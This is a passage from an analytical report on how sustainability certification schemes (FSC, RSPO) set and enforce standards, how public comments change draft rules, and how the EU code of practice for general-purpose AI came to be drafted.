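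More prescriptive rules are not necessarily stricter. A rule to leave every tree within two metres of a stream is precise but protects very little, while a rule that allows logging near a stream only if the fish population does not decline leaves the method open but could rule out most logging. The researchers therefore asked who bears the cost of each added requirement. FSC's additions were more likely to impose costs on firms, while many of SFI's may even have benefited them. This is fairly good evidence that FSC's written standards became more demanding, not just more detailed.

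Auditors also affect what a written rule requires. *Comparing Certification Standards in the U.S.* reports that the American programmes had similar effects in practice on chemical use and on the vegetation that loggers leave beside streams. It also found that some FSC auditors classified little or no American forestry as plantation management, which has its own FSC rules. The 48-issue comparison did not cover the rigour of auditing.

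### Who enforces the standard

A company that breaks the standard has to correct the breach to get or keep its certificate. If it doesn't, the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate, and the company can no longer sell its wood under the label. But the company chooses and pays the certification body, and several compete for the work, so a strict one may lose customers. FSC's main safeguard is Assurance Services International, which can suspend certification bodies that are too lenient.

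In *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification*, Isman (2023) studied every forest that held an FSC certificate for at least a year between 2015 and 2019, using data on its auditor and the number of violations the auditor reported each year. Isman used a statistical model to separate how strict auditors were from how well their clients managed their forests. Auditors differed considerably in rigour, and forest managers were willing to pay substantially more for lenient ones.

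Isman then simulated a higher minimum rigour for audits. Certified forests improved, but some managers dropped out and their forests got worse. Stricter auditing improved certified and uncertified forests taken together up to a point, beyond which it harmed them. The result depends on a model of how managers would react to changes that FSC has not made, but the crisis over intact forests suggests that the threat of withdrawal is real.

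FSC can also directly bar companies that make false claims about their wood. In October 2022 it blocked An Viet Phat Energy for false claims about large volumes of wood. The campaign group Earthsight says the block should have lasted three and a half years, but FSC let the company return after fourteen months. In 2025 members adopted a motion on tracing wood digitally, but it only asks FSC to evaluate such a system and outline a process for further discussion. A separate motion on the expertise and oversight of auditors did not pass.

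### Effects on forests

Certification is voluntary, so certified forests might do better simply because better-run companies join. A good study has to estimate what would have happened to the same forests without certification. Lambin and Thorlakson (2018), in *Sustainability Standards*, found few comparisons of competing programmes that made that estimate.

Isman and co-authors studied Motion 65 itself with a difference-in-differences design. They linked maps of logging concessions to satellite data, certificates and audits in countries with large intact landscapes. They then compared concessions with and without intact forest, before and after the rule changed. Any gap that opened afterwards is the effect of the rule, provided both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. In Russia, concessions with intact forest became less likely to get or keep a certificate. The study also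 found signs that the rule helped to conserve intact landscapes in certified forests, but it found no reduction in tree loss inside those landscapes, so the researchers could not explain the improvement.

Studies of certification in general have also had mixed results. In Sweden, Nordén and colleagues used forest inventory data to compare FSC with its more industry-friendly rival, PEFC. According to Lambin and Thorlakson, the study found no difference between the two. Neither programme led companies to set aside more forest for conservation, preserve more environmentally important areas or leave more trees standing after felling. Isman cites three more studies, from 2018 and 2023, among those that found small or no significant differences between certified and uncertified production.

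The results from Chile are better. Heilmayr and Lambin compared several ways of stopping companies from replacing natural forest with pine and eucalyptus plantations, and found that FSC certification achieved more than campaigners' confrontational approach. In Gabon and the Republic of the Congo, Zwerts and colleagues found that FSC certification benefited large mammals such as gorillas and elephants. Zwerts later proposed Motion 45, partly based on that study. The study was about wildlife, not tree cover, which may explain part of the disagreement, because selective logging can leave the canopy mostly intact while hunters use the new roads to kill off the animals below.

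FSC's annual report highlights the most favourable result on forest cover. Boubacar and Sissoko used data on 70 countries from 2000 to 2021 and concluded that certification helps to maintain and increase forest cover, most strongly in lower-middle-income countries. This is weaker evidence than the studies of individual concessions, because a country's forest cover depends on farming, fires and government policy as well as logging, and a national total cannot show whether the forest was kept in certified areas.

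## The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil: sanctions and effects on forests

FSC relaxed its rule on intact forests partly because certified loggers could leave. Palm oil growers can also leave their certification scheme, the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), but many of their largest customers are members too. RSPO began in 2004, after WWF and the consumer goods company Unilever held a conference in 2003 that drew 200 participants from 16 countries (Winters, Kuo and colleagues, *Designing for value*, 2015). Oil palm grows in the tropics, mostly in Indonesia and Malaysia, and often replaces rainforest. RSPO writes a standard for plantations, the Principles and Criteria, and outside auditors check growers against it. Sales of certified oil reached 16.2 million tonnes in 2025, 20 per cent of world supply (Eco-Business, *RSPO Impact Report 2026*, 2026).

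### Who votes and who pays

RSPO divides its voting members into seven sectors. Growers have 25 per cent of the votes in the annual assembly and four of the sixteen board seats. The other six sectors are processors and traders, consumer goods manufacturers, retailers, banks and investors, environmental groups, and social groups. Each has 12.5 per cent of the votes and two seats. Under *The Statutes of The Roundtable On Sustainable Palm Oil* (2024), a resolution needs a simple majority of the weighted vote, and abstentions count towards the total. Unlike FSC's chambers, no RSPO sector has a veto, so a rule that every grower opposes can pass with the other sectors' 75 per cent.

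In April 2013, growers tried and failed to block a revised standard. About 210 members voted for it and six against, according to The Star's *Oil Palm Growers Fail To Block Adoption of New RSPO Principles* (2013), which put the growers' share at only 15.4 per cent. Most members buy, process or finance palm oil, or campaign about it, so they can vote for stricter rules on clearing land that don't restrict any land of their own.

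Members who attend share their sector's votes equally, so a vote counts for more in a sector with low attendance. The table uses the attendance RSPO (2025) reported for its November 2025 assembly, including proxies, and assumes that everyone voted.

| Sector | Share of the vote | Members voting | Weight of each member's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growers | 25% | 75 | 0.33 points |
| Processors and traders | 12.5% | 47 | 0.27 points |
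| Consumer goods manufacturers | 12.5% | 14 | 0.89 points |
| Retailers | 12.5% | 7 | 1.79 points |
| Banks and investors | 12.5% | 2 | 6.25 points |
| Environmental groups | 12.5% | 14 | 0.89 points |
| Social groups | 12.5% | 12 | 1.04 points |

Each bank had as much weight as about nineteen growers. That weight mattered when the same assembly voted to postpone the latest standard by six months, to 31 May 2026. Colombia's growers' federation and four other Latin American members proposed the delay, arguing in RSPO's *General Assembly 22-2D* that RSPO had not finished the audit rules, the living wage procedure or the training materials for lead auditors. The resolution passed with 58.94 per cent. Even if every grower supported it, about 34 of those points came from other sectors. The two banks held 12.5 points between them, more than the nine points by which it passed.

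The banks' seats on the board have been empty since that meeting, and one retailers' seat is also vacant. Nobody stood for any of these seats in November 2026, according to RSPO's *Updates & Announcement* (2026). Malaysian and Indonesian growers once proposed that an assembly should be valid only if every sector was represented, according to a news item republished by the Malaysian Palm Oil Board. RSPO instead requires 80 voting members from any sector. In 2011, when the threshold was half the membership, the assembly fell about 50 members short and the board went ahead with the voting anyway.

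Growers have also long complained that they pay for certification while too few customers buy the certified oil. RSPO responded by setting purchase targets for members that are not growers. In 2026 its board extended these targets to all the downstream operations that those members own (Palm Oil Magazine, *RSPO Tightens 2026 Shared Responsibility Rules to Accelerate CSPO Adoption*, 2026). The buyers who vote for strict rules now have an obligation too, though buying certified oil still costs them less than giving up land costs a grower.

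### The rule on clearing forest

The 2007 standard required that new plantings since November 2005 "have not replaced primary forest" or land needed to maintain high conservation values, such as rare species, clean water or a community's sacred sites. This left a large gap, because much of Indonesia's lowland forest had already been logged and so was no longer primary. A grower could clear it if an assessment found no high conservation values there.

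The 2013 revision kept that rule and, from 2014, required growers to estimate the carbon stored on a proposed site and plan to minimise emissions from developing it. This made clearing carbon-rich forest harder to justify but did not prohibit it.

The RSPO (2018) standard closed the gap with this requirement: "Land clearing since 15 November 2018 has not damaged HCVs or HCS forests." HCVs are the high conservation values of the older rule, and HCS stands for high carbon stock. Growers had to identify HCS forests with a published toolkit, the High Carbon Stock Approach, which sorts vegetation into classes from dense forest to open land and protects the denser ones, including forest that is growing back after logging. The 2018 standard also banned new planting on peat of any depth. It was stricter on all three dimensions of stringency, since it covered more land, prescribed the method of assessment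 and left growers less to clear.

Members voted on the next version of the standard in November 2024. It kept the cut-off dates but redefined high carbon stock forest as forest whose clearance would release more carbon than the new development could gain over one planting cycle. Mongabay's *New standard for ethical palm oil faces backlash before it's even issued* (2024) quotes the definition and a warning from Grant Rosoman of Greenpeace that growers could count carbon gains on land they never intended to plant.

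Suppose a grower has 1,000 hectares, half of it regrowing forest that holds 60 tonnes of carbon per hectare. Clearing the forest releases 30,000 tonnes, and palms planted there at 40 tonnes per hectare would store only 20,000. If the grower also leaves the other 500 hectares to recover, and they gain 25 tonnes per hectare, the total gain is 32,500 tonnes, more than the clearing released. By this arithmetic the forest no longer counts as high carbon stock, although the recovering land might have gained the same carbon anyway.

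RSPO's chief executive, Joseph D'Cruz, denied that the definition weakened the standard. RSPO (2024) pointed out that the text still referred to the manual for assessing both kinds of protected land, and that this manual incorporates parts of the toolkit. This only partly answers the concern, because a grower in a dispute would presumably rely on the definition. Members adopted the package with 96.18 per cent of the weighted vote.

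RSPO later dropped the weaker definition, which an almost unanimous vote had approved. The version that took effect on 31 May 2026, which RSPO updated that February, again defines high carbon stock forests as those identified with the toolkit. RSPO restored this stronger wording without putting it to another assembly, and none of the resolutions at the 2025 assembly concerned the definition.

National groups in RSPO have less room to weaken the rule than those in FSC had. They can adapt the standard to their country and make it stricter, but they can't reduce its requirements, and the general standard applies until the national version is finished.

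### Why the rule became stricter

Members voted to adopt each change, but the 2018 rule originated mostly outside the assembly. Greenpeace had campaigned against Golden Agri-Resources, a large Indonesian grower, and the two then worked with others on what became the toolkit. In December 2013 Wilmar, the largest palm oil trader, pledged to stop buying oil linked to deforestation, and other big traders and brands made similar promises. Growers who wanted to sell to these companies had to meet a stricter standard than RSPO's. In 2018, institutional investors also publicly urged RSPO to strengthen its standard.

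By the time members voted, many of the largest buyers had already promised what the new rule required. RSPO consulted extensively, holding two 60-day public comment periods, 17 workshops in ten countries and six task force meetings. It is hard to say how much of the result the consultation explains, because the buyers' pledges would have put pressure on growers whatever the workshops concluded. The process did turn separate corporate promises into one rule that auditors check.

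This fits the argument about fallbacks. If the 2018 vote had failed, a grower selling to Europe would still not have been free to clear forest, because its customers had their own rules. D'Cruz similarly says that many growers want a strong standard because it gives them credibility in the market. The argument applies less well to growers who sell mainly in markets where few buyers ask about forests.

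### Who writes the text, and who can follow it

A subset of members drafts the standard, and the board then puts it to the assembly. In 2024 the board put the standards for large growers and independent smallholders in a single resolution, so members could not accept one and reject the other. Ordinary members can also propose resolutions, but only with backers from at least three sectors, so the two NGO sectors cannot propose one without a company's backing.

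The board decides by consensus, unlike the assembly, so small sectors probably have more influence over a draft than over the final vote. In mid-2024 a consultation draft dropped the requirement that growers have the free, prior and informed consent of existing land users for plantations already in operation, and weakened the wording for new ones. Marcus Colchester of the Forest Peoples Programme, a human rights group, told Mongabay that companies had found the process too onerous. Campaign groups moved to reject the draft, and negotiations restored the 2018 requirement before the vote. D'Cruz denied that RSPO had set out to weaken the rule. Colchester was well placed to know what changed because his organisation had a seat on the board at the time, but he took part in the dispute, so his account of the reasons is not neutral.

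Formal seats matter less if people cannot take part in the discussion. *Voluntary standards, expert knowledge and the governance of sustainability networks* (Ponte and Cheyns, 2013) compares RSPO with the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries, and examines what kinds of knowledge count in each body and how the format of meetings favours some speakers. Both bodies rely heavily on technical expertise. A fishery has to show the state of its fish stocks, which is much easier for an industrial fleet with government scientists behind it than for a village with no stock data. In RSPO, participants negotiate over indicators and wording as representatives of a sector. That is routine work for a company's sustainability manager, but the format makes it hard to use a smallholder's account of what happened to a particular piece of land.

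RSPO's membership fees are not enough to fund its working groups, so interested members or outside donors have to pay for experts, travel and meetings. Members with a budget therefore find it easier to keep work on a technical question going. RSPO has made some allowances for smallholders. They have one of the growers' four board seats, groups with less than 1,000 hectares pay €250 a year instead of €2,000, and independent smallholders have had their own standard since 2019. These measures help smallholders join and comply, but they do less to help someone argue over a carbon threshold in a second language.

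### Compensation as a substitute for expulsion

As in the FSC, a grower that breaks the standard can lose its certificate. Separately, an RSPO complaints panel can suspend or end a company's membership without asking the board. The panel's members are unpaid, and the statutes separate their powers from the board's.

A grower that clears land without the required assessment does not automatically face either penalty. It can instead go through RSPO's Remediation and Compensation Procedure, which requires it to repair the damage or compensate for it. This is sensible because RSPO wants companies with a bad record to join and improve, and some inherit the breach when they buy another firm. But the procedure does little to deter clearing if companies can enter it and not finish. A 2020 independent review cited by Mongabay found that members had disclosed up to a million hectares of non-compliant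 clearing. Only 18 per cent of cases had completed the process, and in more than 98 per cent there was no evidence of repair on the ground.

People inside these schemes share some of the doubts. For *Stakeholder Perceptions of the Environmental Effectiveness of Multi-stakeholder Initiatives*, Okereke and Stacewicz (2018) interviewed 82 people who had helped to set or apply standards for palm oil, soy, cotton and timber, 25 of them mainly involved with RSPO. Interviewees thought the schemes had established norms of good practice, but many doubted that the schemes could transform a sector, citing inadequate monitoring. Perceptions are weak evidence of what happens in forests, though doubts carry more weight when they come from people with a stake in the scheme's reputation.

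### The suspension of IOI

IOI, a Malaysian group, was a founding member of RSPO and one of its larger certified growers. In April 2015 Aidenvironment, a Dutch research group, complained to RSPO about three of IOI's plantation companies in the Ketapang district of Indonesian Borneo. It alleged that they had cleared rainforest, planted on deep peat and started work without the necessary permits. RSPO's complaints panel found IOI's response inadequate and suspended certification for the whole group from 1 April 2016.

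IOI could still sell palm oil, but not as certified. It also owned refineries that supplied food manufacturers in Europe and North America, and customers including Unilever, Mars and Kellogg announced they would stop buying from it. Moody's put IOI's credit rating on review for a downgrade. In May IOI sued RSPO in Zurich, where RSPO has its legal seat, and dropped the case a month later. RSPO accepted IOI's plan for corrective action and lifted the suspension in August, about four months after it began. Greenpeace thought this was too soon and blockaded IOI's refinery in Rotterdam in September.

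Nearly all of the cost to IOI came from customers acting on the panel's public finding. They could act at once because they had already promised not to buy oil linked to deforestation, and buying from a supplier that RSPO had suspended was hard to defend. Because RSPO suspended the whole group, IOI also could not keep selling certified oil from its other estates during the dispute.

The same panel had much less power over Indofood, an Indonesian food company that sells mostly at home. Labour groups complained about conditions on its plantations, and in November 2018 the panel ordered Indofood's plantation company to correct many violations. The plantation company instead left RSPO in January 2019. Indofood continued to sell its instant noodles in Indonesia, where few customers look for certification.

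### Did certification save forest?

Comparing certified plantations with uncertified ones is a misleading way to measure certification's effect on forests. Growers with little forest left have the most reason to certify, because they give up almost nothing by promising not to clear it. Many of their estates also predate November 2005, so they have no later clearing to compensate for.

Suppose one plantation of 10,000 hectares has 200 hectares of forest and another of the same size has 4,000. If each loses 10 per cent of its forest in a year, the first loses 20 hectares and the second 400. The first then has one-twentieth as much deforestation per hectare of plantation. If it happens to be certified, certification will appear to have reduced deforestation, when the difference comes from how much forest each plantation had to begin with.

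In *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (2018), Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues mapped about 188,000 square kilometres of certified and uncertified plantations and combined the maps with annual satellite data on tree cover loss and fires from 2001 to 2015. They used statistical matching to compare forest loss over time in certified plantations and similar uncertified ones. Certification reduced deforestation by 33 per cent, from an estimated 9.8 per cent a year without it to 6.6 per cent. It had no detectable effect on forest loss in peatlands or on the number of fires.

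A cut of a third is substantial, but it applied to very little forest. By 2015, certified plantations contained less than 1 per cent of the forest remaining in Indonesian oil palm plantations. For every 100 hectares of remaining forest, the lower rate saved about three hectares in a year. Matching accounts only for characteristics that researchers can measure, so other differences between firms could explain some of the reduction. For example, a company that cares more about its reputation might be more likely to certify its plantations and also clear less forest.

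Other studies found less benefit from certification. Morgans, Meijaard and colleagues (2018) compared certified and uncertified plantations in Indonesian Borneo on measures that included fires, orangutan numbers and local poverty. They found no significant difference on any of them, though certified plantations seemed to have better yields. Cattau, Marlier and DeFries (2016) found that certified plantations did better on fires only in wetter years and away from peat, where fires were unlikely anyway and do less damage.

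A 2020 study by Heilmayr, Carlson and Benedict found that certification also affected deforestation outside certified plantations. Such spillovers can bias comparisons of certified and uncertified land in either direction. If a company stops clearing forest on its certified estate but clears more on another, the comparison overstates the scheme's benefit. If uncertified neighbours clear less because they hope to sell to the same mill, the comparison understates it.

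The data in Carlson and colleagues' study end in 2015, so the results measure the effects of RSPO's looser 2007 and 2013 rules. In 2018, RSPO protected high carbon stock forest and banned new planting on all peat. The 2018 rules should do more to protect each hectare of forest they cover, but they also give growers with a lot of forest another reason not to join.

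## What happened to 7,945 comments on sustainability standards

It is hard to tell how much public comments changed RSPO's 2018 rule on clearing forest. The same is true of most very large processes, in which a few people draft or vote and everyone else comments on a text. Contributors to the EU code also commented on its drafts, so it matters what usually happens to such comments. In *Effects of stakeholder input on voluntary sustainability standards*, van der Ven (2022) checked whether each of 7,945 comments on eight draft standards led to the requested change in the next version.

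### How the study traced a comment

Six organisations ran the eight consultations. Three drafts on farmed fish drew 24, 74 and 89 comments. Drafts on jewellery, water use, aluminium and cotton drew between 124 and 352 each. The Sustainable Agriculture Network's draft for farms and cattle producers drew 6,844.

The organisations followed similar procedures. Each published a draft for at least 60 days, usually collected comments through a web form or template, and sometimes held further rounds of 30 days. A committee then approved a revised text and a higher body signed it off. Commenters had no vote, and the organisation did not have to accept any of their requests.

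Two graduate students coded every comment by hand. They sorted the commenters into nine types, including companies, industry associations, campaign groups and auditors, and the comments into seven aims. A request to drop a criterion or make it easier to meet counted as weakening, and a request for a more demanding one counted as strengthening. They recorded a change if the section the comment addressed was different in the next version, and either tracked changes marked the difference or the new text matched the comment's words or full meaning.

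To check reliability, both students coded the same 794 comments and reached a kappa of 0.81. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would have made them agree on 40 per cent of the comments, a kappa of 0.81 means that they agreed on about 89 per cent. That is a good score, but it only shows that the students applied the categories alike. It doesn't show whether comments caused changes, because the students could have agreed about a change that the organisation had already planned.

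### Which comments succeeded

A change followed 619 of the comments, or 7.8 per cent.

| What the comment did | Comments | Followed by a change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to weaken a rule | 845 | 240 | 28.4% |
| Asked to clarify a rule | 1,799 | 256 | 14.2% |
| Asked to strengthen a rule | 519 | 42 | 8.1% |
| Asked to adapt a rule to a region | 328 | 15 | 4.6% |
| Asked a question | 456 | 13 | 2.9% |
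| Agreed with the draft | 3,201 | 4 | 0.1% |
| Other | 797 | 49 | 6.1% |

The paper's table gives 605 weakening comments and 477 strengthening ones under "total", but those figures leave out the comments that succeeded. The percentages are correct only if the totals are 845 and 519, which match the paper's separate count of comments by author.

Most successful requests were to weaken a rule, more because of what standard setters accepted than because of what commenters asked for. Commenters asked to weaken a rule 1.6 times as often as they asked to strengthen one, and weakening requests were 3.5 times as likely to succeed. As a result, 5.7 weakening requests succeeded for each strengthening request that did. If standard setters had accepted weakening requests at the same 8.1 per cent rate as strengthening requests, about 68 would have succeeded instead of 240.

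Some consultations may accept more comments than others, and the kinds of comments common in those consultations would then look more persuasive than they are. Van der Ven therefore used a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a comment changes its odds of success and lets each consultation have its own starting rate. With the type of author held constant, asking for a weaker rule multiplied the odds of success by about eight. A comment with a 5 per cent chance would have had about a 30 per cent chance if it had asked for a weaker rule.

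The figure of eight overstates the advantage of weakening comments because the comparison group includes the 3,201 comments that only agreed with the draft and so asked for nothing. In the raw counts, the odds for weakening comments were seven times those for all other comments, but less than four times those for other comments that asked for something, which is still a large advantage.

### Industry, small firms and requests for stricter rules

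Companies did worse than van der Ven expected. They and their associations wrote 66 per cent of the comments whose authors the students could identify, but the odds that a company's comment would succeed were less than half those of other comments. This is probably because 55 per cent of companies' comments only agreed with the draft. Auditors were the only other group with significantly lower odds in the basic model, and 61 per cent of their comments also only agreed with the draft.

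The last of the five models adds a term for companies that ask to weaken a rule, and in that case their comments appear to succeed more often than other people's. But the term barely improves the model's fit, which is strange if the effect is as large as the coefficient implies, so it seems safer not to rely on that result.

Small and medium-sized firms had about twice the odds of success, although van der Ven had expected them to do badly because few can spare someone to read a draft standard closely. If the model also counts them as companies, as the coding scheme suggests, this advantage roughly cancels the disadvantage companies had, and they did about as well as commenters outside industry. Of the smaller firms' successful comments, 51 per cent weakened a rule and 2 per cent strengthened one.

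The regression did not find that asking for a stricter rule hurt a comment's chances. But before any adjustment for who made them, comments asking for stricter rules succeeded 8.1 per cent of the time, compared with 13.6 per cent for comments that asked for something else. Their success rate was close to the 7.8 per cent average for all comments only because that average includes comments that merely agreed.

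Companies and campaign groups both asked to strengthen rules. Campaign groups did so in 14 per cent of their comments and companies in 5 per cent, but companies wrote so many more comments that they made 147 such requests to the campaign groups' 122. Some companies gain when a rule shuts out competitors. In the jewellery consultation, for example, one company wanted to ban buying from unregistered small-scale miners.

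### Did the standards get weaker?

The Sustainable Agriculture Network's consultation supplied 86 per cent of the comments, so the totals mostly reflect one organisation. But at five of the six standard setters, comments that would have weakened a standard had the highest success rate. The exception was the Aquaculture Stewardship Council, whose three fish consultations drew only 187 comments.

Anonymity is a bigger obstacle to identifying who asked for weaker rules. About 40 per cent of the comments were anonymous, nearly all of them in the same large consultation. The anonymous comments include 434 of the 845 requests to weaken a rule, so nobody can now tell whether about half of those requests came from large companies, small farms or others.

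The data don't capture influence outside the comment form. A company that had already persuaded the drafters privately would have no reason to comment later, except perhaps to agree. If a campaign group's general complaint led the drafters to rethink a chapter, that influence isn't counted either, because the coders could match only specific comments to specific changes. Campaigners may therefore have had more or less influence relative to companies than the data suggest.

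The count is also of comments rather than changes, so if thirty farms ask the organisation to remove the same record-keeping rule and it does, that is recorded as thirty successes. The coding gives each successful comment the same weight, although one new pesticide ban could matter more than a dozen deleted forms.

An accepted weakening may also be an improvement. Suppose a draft requires farms to test their water every week, and some farms are two days' travel from a laboratory. Changing to monthly tests counts as weakening because the rule becomes easier to meet, but the weekly rule would have excluded those farms or led them to invent results. Van der Ven's coding cannot distinguish such corrections from concessions to firms that found a workable rule expensive. It also doesn't distinguish stricter paperwork from stricter performance, a difference that Judge-Lord and colleagues had shown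 to be important in forestry.

The study is strong evidence that comment periods seldom make a draft stricter, and that drafters respond more readily to complaints about cost than to requests for more ambitious standards. It is weaker evidence that consultation made the finished standards laxer, because drafters who expect complaints may start with a stricter draft than they would have written otherwise.

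The likely mechanism here is standard setters' need for industry support. Many depend on licence fees from the companies they certify, and van der Ven suggests that a lower bar makes that support easier to win. Commenters could not block a text, unlike the reluctant groups in the worked example of five blocs. The campaign groups that got the consent requirement back into RSPO's 2024 draft had more power than commenters because, as members, they could move to reject the text.

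### What the eight consultations say about size

The study may not be able to show whether size itself dilutes a rule, although its consultations drew between 24 and 6,844 comments. The success rate ranged from 3 to 13 per cent across the standards. If the seven smaller consultations all fell within that range, their 1,101 comments produced between 33 and 143 of the 619 successes. The largest consultation produced the other 476 to 586, a rate of about 7 to 9 per cent. That is close to the middle of the range, and the highest and lowest rates both came from much smaller consultations.

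This is weak evidence that size makes little difference, because the eight also differed in product, year and the kind of organisation in charge. The number of comments is also a poor measure of how many people took part, because the typical comment was a short remark on one criterion. A single diligent participant could have contributed dozens, so the 6,844 comments may have come from far fewer people.

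Van der Ven's follow-up paper, *A Comparison of Stakeholder Engagement Practices in Voluntary Sustainability Standards*, used the same comments to compare kinds of organisation. It reports that schemes founded and first funded by business averaged between 16 and 31 per cent more industry comments than those founded jointly with campaign groups. But industry comments were no more influential in the business-founded schemes, and requests to weaken or clarify a rule were the most successful in both. In every kind of scheme, groups that had helped to design the standard at the start sent a disproportionate share of the comments, so the open invitation brought in a narrower range of people than the totals suggest.

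Kreider makes the opposing case in *Credible Standards Benefit from Multi-stakeholder Standard-setting*, writing as executive director of ISEAL, an association of sustainability schemes whose code requires them to consult. She argues that people who help to make a standard are more likely to welcome it, so more producers adopt it. Her main example is the Aquaculture Stewardship Council, whose standards grew out of more than a decade of meetings with over 2,000 farmers, scientists, retailers and campaigners. The council is also the only standard setter in van der Ven's data where comments asking for weaker rules were not the most successful. Perhaps the meetings had settled the arguments about cost before anyone published a draft, but 187 comments are too few to test this. Kreider's claim about adoption is compatible with van der Ven's findings, because producers can more readily adopt a rule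 that is easier to meet.

### Mass comments in American rulemaking

Comment periods for American federal regulations work on a far larger scale and have legal force. An agency must invite comments from anyone on a proposed regulation and answer the significant ones, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored them. The law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, so a thousand copies of one argument have the same legal weight as one copy.

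The volume has grown anyway, from an average of about 46,000 published comments a year on the main federal website in 2000 to 2007 to 1.52 million a year in 2016 to 2025 (Marcum and Paine, 2026, *How Many Comments is a Lot?*). A small number of controversial proposals attract most of them. In the extreme case, the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 proceeding on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, drew about 25 million comments on the commission's own website.

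Even the total comment counts were unreliable until recently. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a form that let anyone who attached a file state how many people the file represented, up to 999,999, and added that number to the public count. In a test, Marcum and Haddad raised one proposal's count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants that had received only about 164,000. The agency that runs the website removed the question in September 2026.

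*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) covers 42.3 million comments that 44 federal agencies received between 2016 and 2026. It groups near-identical comments so that campaigns do not swamp the rest, and uses language models to match comments to individual provisions. When agencies modified a provision, they took wording directly from 11 per cent of the comments matched to it and responded to another 12 per cent in their own words. For newly added provisions, the figures were 26 and 32 per cent. These rates cover only comments on provisions that changed, so they are not directly comparable with van der Ven's lower figure of 7.8 per cent.

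Van der Ven's method doesn't count how often criteria change when nobody comments on them. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) provides such a baseline for the US Environmental Protection Agency. Fan and Yao extracted 12,243 separate obligations from 29 proposed rules and found that commenters had addressed only 5.6 per cent of them. The agency revised 69.0 per cent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5 per cent of those that fewer than five had addressed. Since it revised about half of the obligations that drew few or no comments, some of van der Ven's 619 changes would presumably also have happened without comments.

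Within a single rulemaking, the link between attention and revision was weaker. The odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for heavily commented obligations, but the plausible range of 0.83 to 2.87 includes no effect. Agencies may simply revise a lot in the rules that attract many comments.

Fan and Yao also checked whether it mattered if comments supported or opposed an obligation. The agency revised 62.3 per cent of the obligations that drew at least one opponent and 68.3 per cent of those that drew at least one supporter, a gap that chance could explain. This is consistent with van der Ven's main result, because opponents don't always want an obligation weakened. An environmental group may oppose a pollution limit because it is too lax. But it suggests that the agency was not counting votes for and against. Form letters made up about a third of the comments that addressed an obligation,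 and counting each batch once did not remove the link between attention and revision across rules.

Researchers also tend to discount short or repeated comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of how commenters present evidence in federal proceedings related to AI, excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages. Individuals wrote about 80 per cent of them, and nearly all the rest were form letters. Excluding short comments is a sensible way to find evidence, but it means that a person who spends ten minutes on a comment is very unlikely to be counted as providing any.

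### Comments written by AI

Bodies that decide by a vote may respond to the number of comments, which agency lawyers need not do. In 2025 the air quality regulator for greater Los Angeles considered rules to phase down gas heaters and other gas appliances. According to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation that Government Technology republished, more than 20,000 comments against the proposal came from CiviClick, a company that sells an AI-powered advocacy platform. *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?*, from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that the board rejected the rules by seven votes to five and that its spokesperson called the number of comments unusually high. The vote was close enough that the comments could have changed the result, though members may have had other reasons for their votes.

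Campaigners for the rules allege that the platform used people's names without permission, rather than drafting messages for real supporters. When the regulator's staff contacted a sample of the named commenters, at least three said they had not written the message or knew nothing about it, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026). Three cases are enough to justify an investigation, but they don't show how many of the 20,000 comments were false.

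AI-written comments are uncommon in some proceedings. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran 144 comments from two sets of technical communications proceedings through a detector, which rated 131 as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. Most of those comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, which already pay people to write them. The risk is probably greater where a campaign wants to show a large number of comments. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) cites a June 2026 Bloomberg report that some agencies were considering systems to screen out AI-generated comments. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, opened a project on processing comments that April, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026).

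Honest use of AI could also change what a comment record contains. Spangher and colleagues asked several language models, the strongest of which was GPT-5, to comment on 558 proposed rules and compared the results with people's comments. The models imitated the style of real comments well, but only 18 to 30 per cent of their claims matched one that a person had made. About 60 per cent of GPT-5 mini's claims concerned procedure, compared with 16 per cent of people's. Only 5 per cent of its claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30 per cent of people's.

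Most of the models agreed more with government and industry commenters than with labour unions, and telling a model to write as a union changed this only a little. These models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may do better. Spangher and colleagues found that giving GPT-5 facts from other comments helped more than giving it a persona, which suggests it lacked information about what each group wanted. If many people used tools like these to comment on a safety rule, drafters could receive thousands of polite requests to adjust the wording and fewer objections to the rule itself. At least seven federal agencies already report using AI to help analyse comments, so similar leanings could also affect which objections drafters notice.

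## How the EU code for general-purpose AI was drafted

The thirteen experts who wrote the EU code could accept or ignore any comment they received, like the standard setters in van der Ven's study. The companies the code was meant for had another way to influence it, because they could refuse to sign.

### Why the Act left the details to a code

The AI Act gives little detail on how to make an advanced model safe. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It does not specify which tests to run, who should run them or how quickly a report must arrive. Legislators settled these rules in a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, by the Brussels group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl. The two groups, which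 campaign against corporate lobbying, argue that tech companies had got most of the binding duties weakened by then, and that important safeguards were left to a voluntary code.

A code also made practical sense because methods for testing these models change within months, while amending an EU law takes years. EU product law usually solves this problem with harmonised standards, and the AI Act relies on them heavily, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, gave the work on AI to a joint committee, JTC 21, where delegates from national standards bodies draft by consensus. Each draft then goes through a public enquiry and normally a formal vote.

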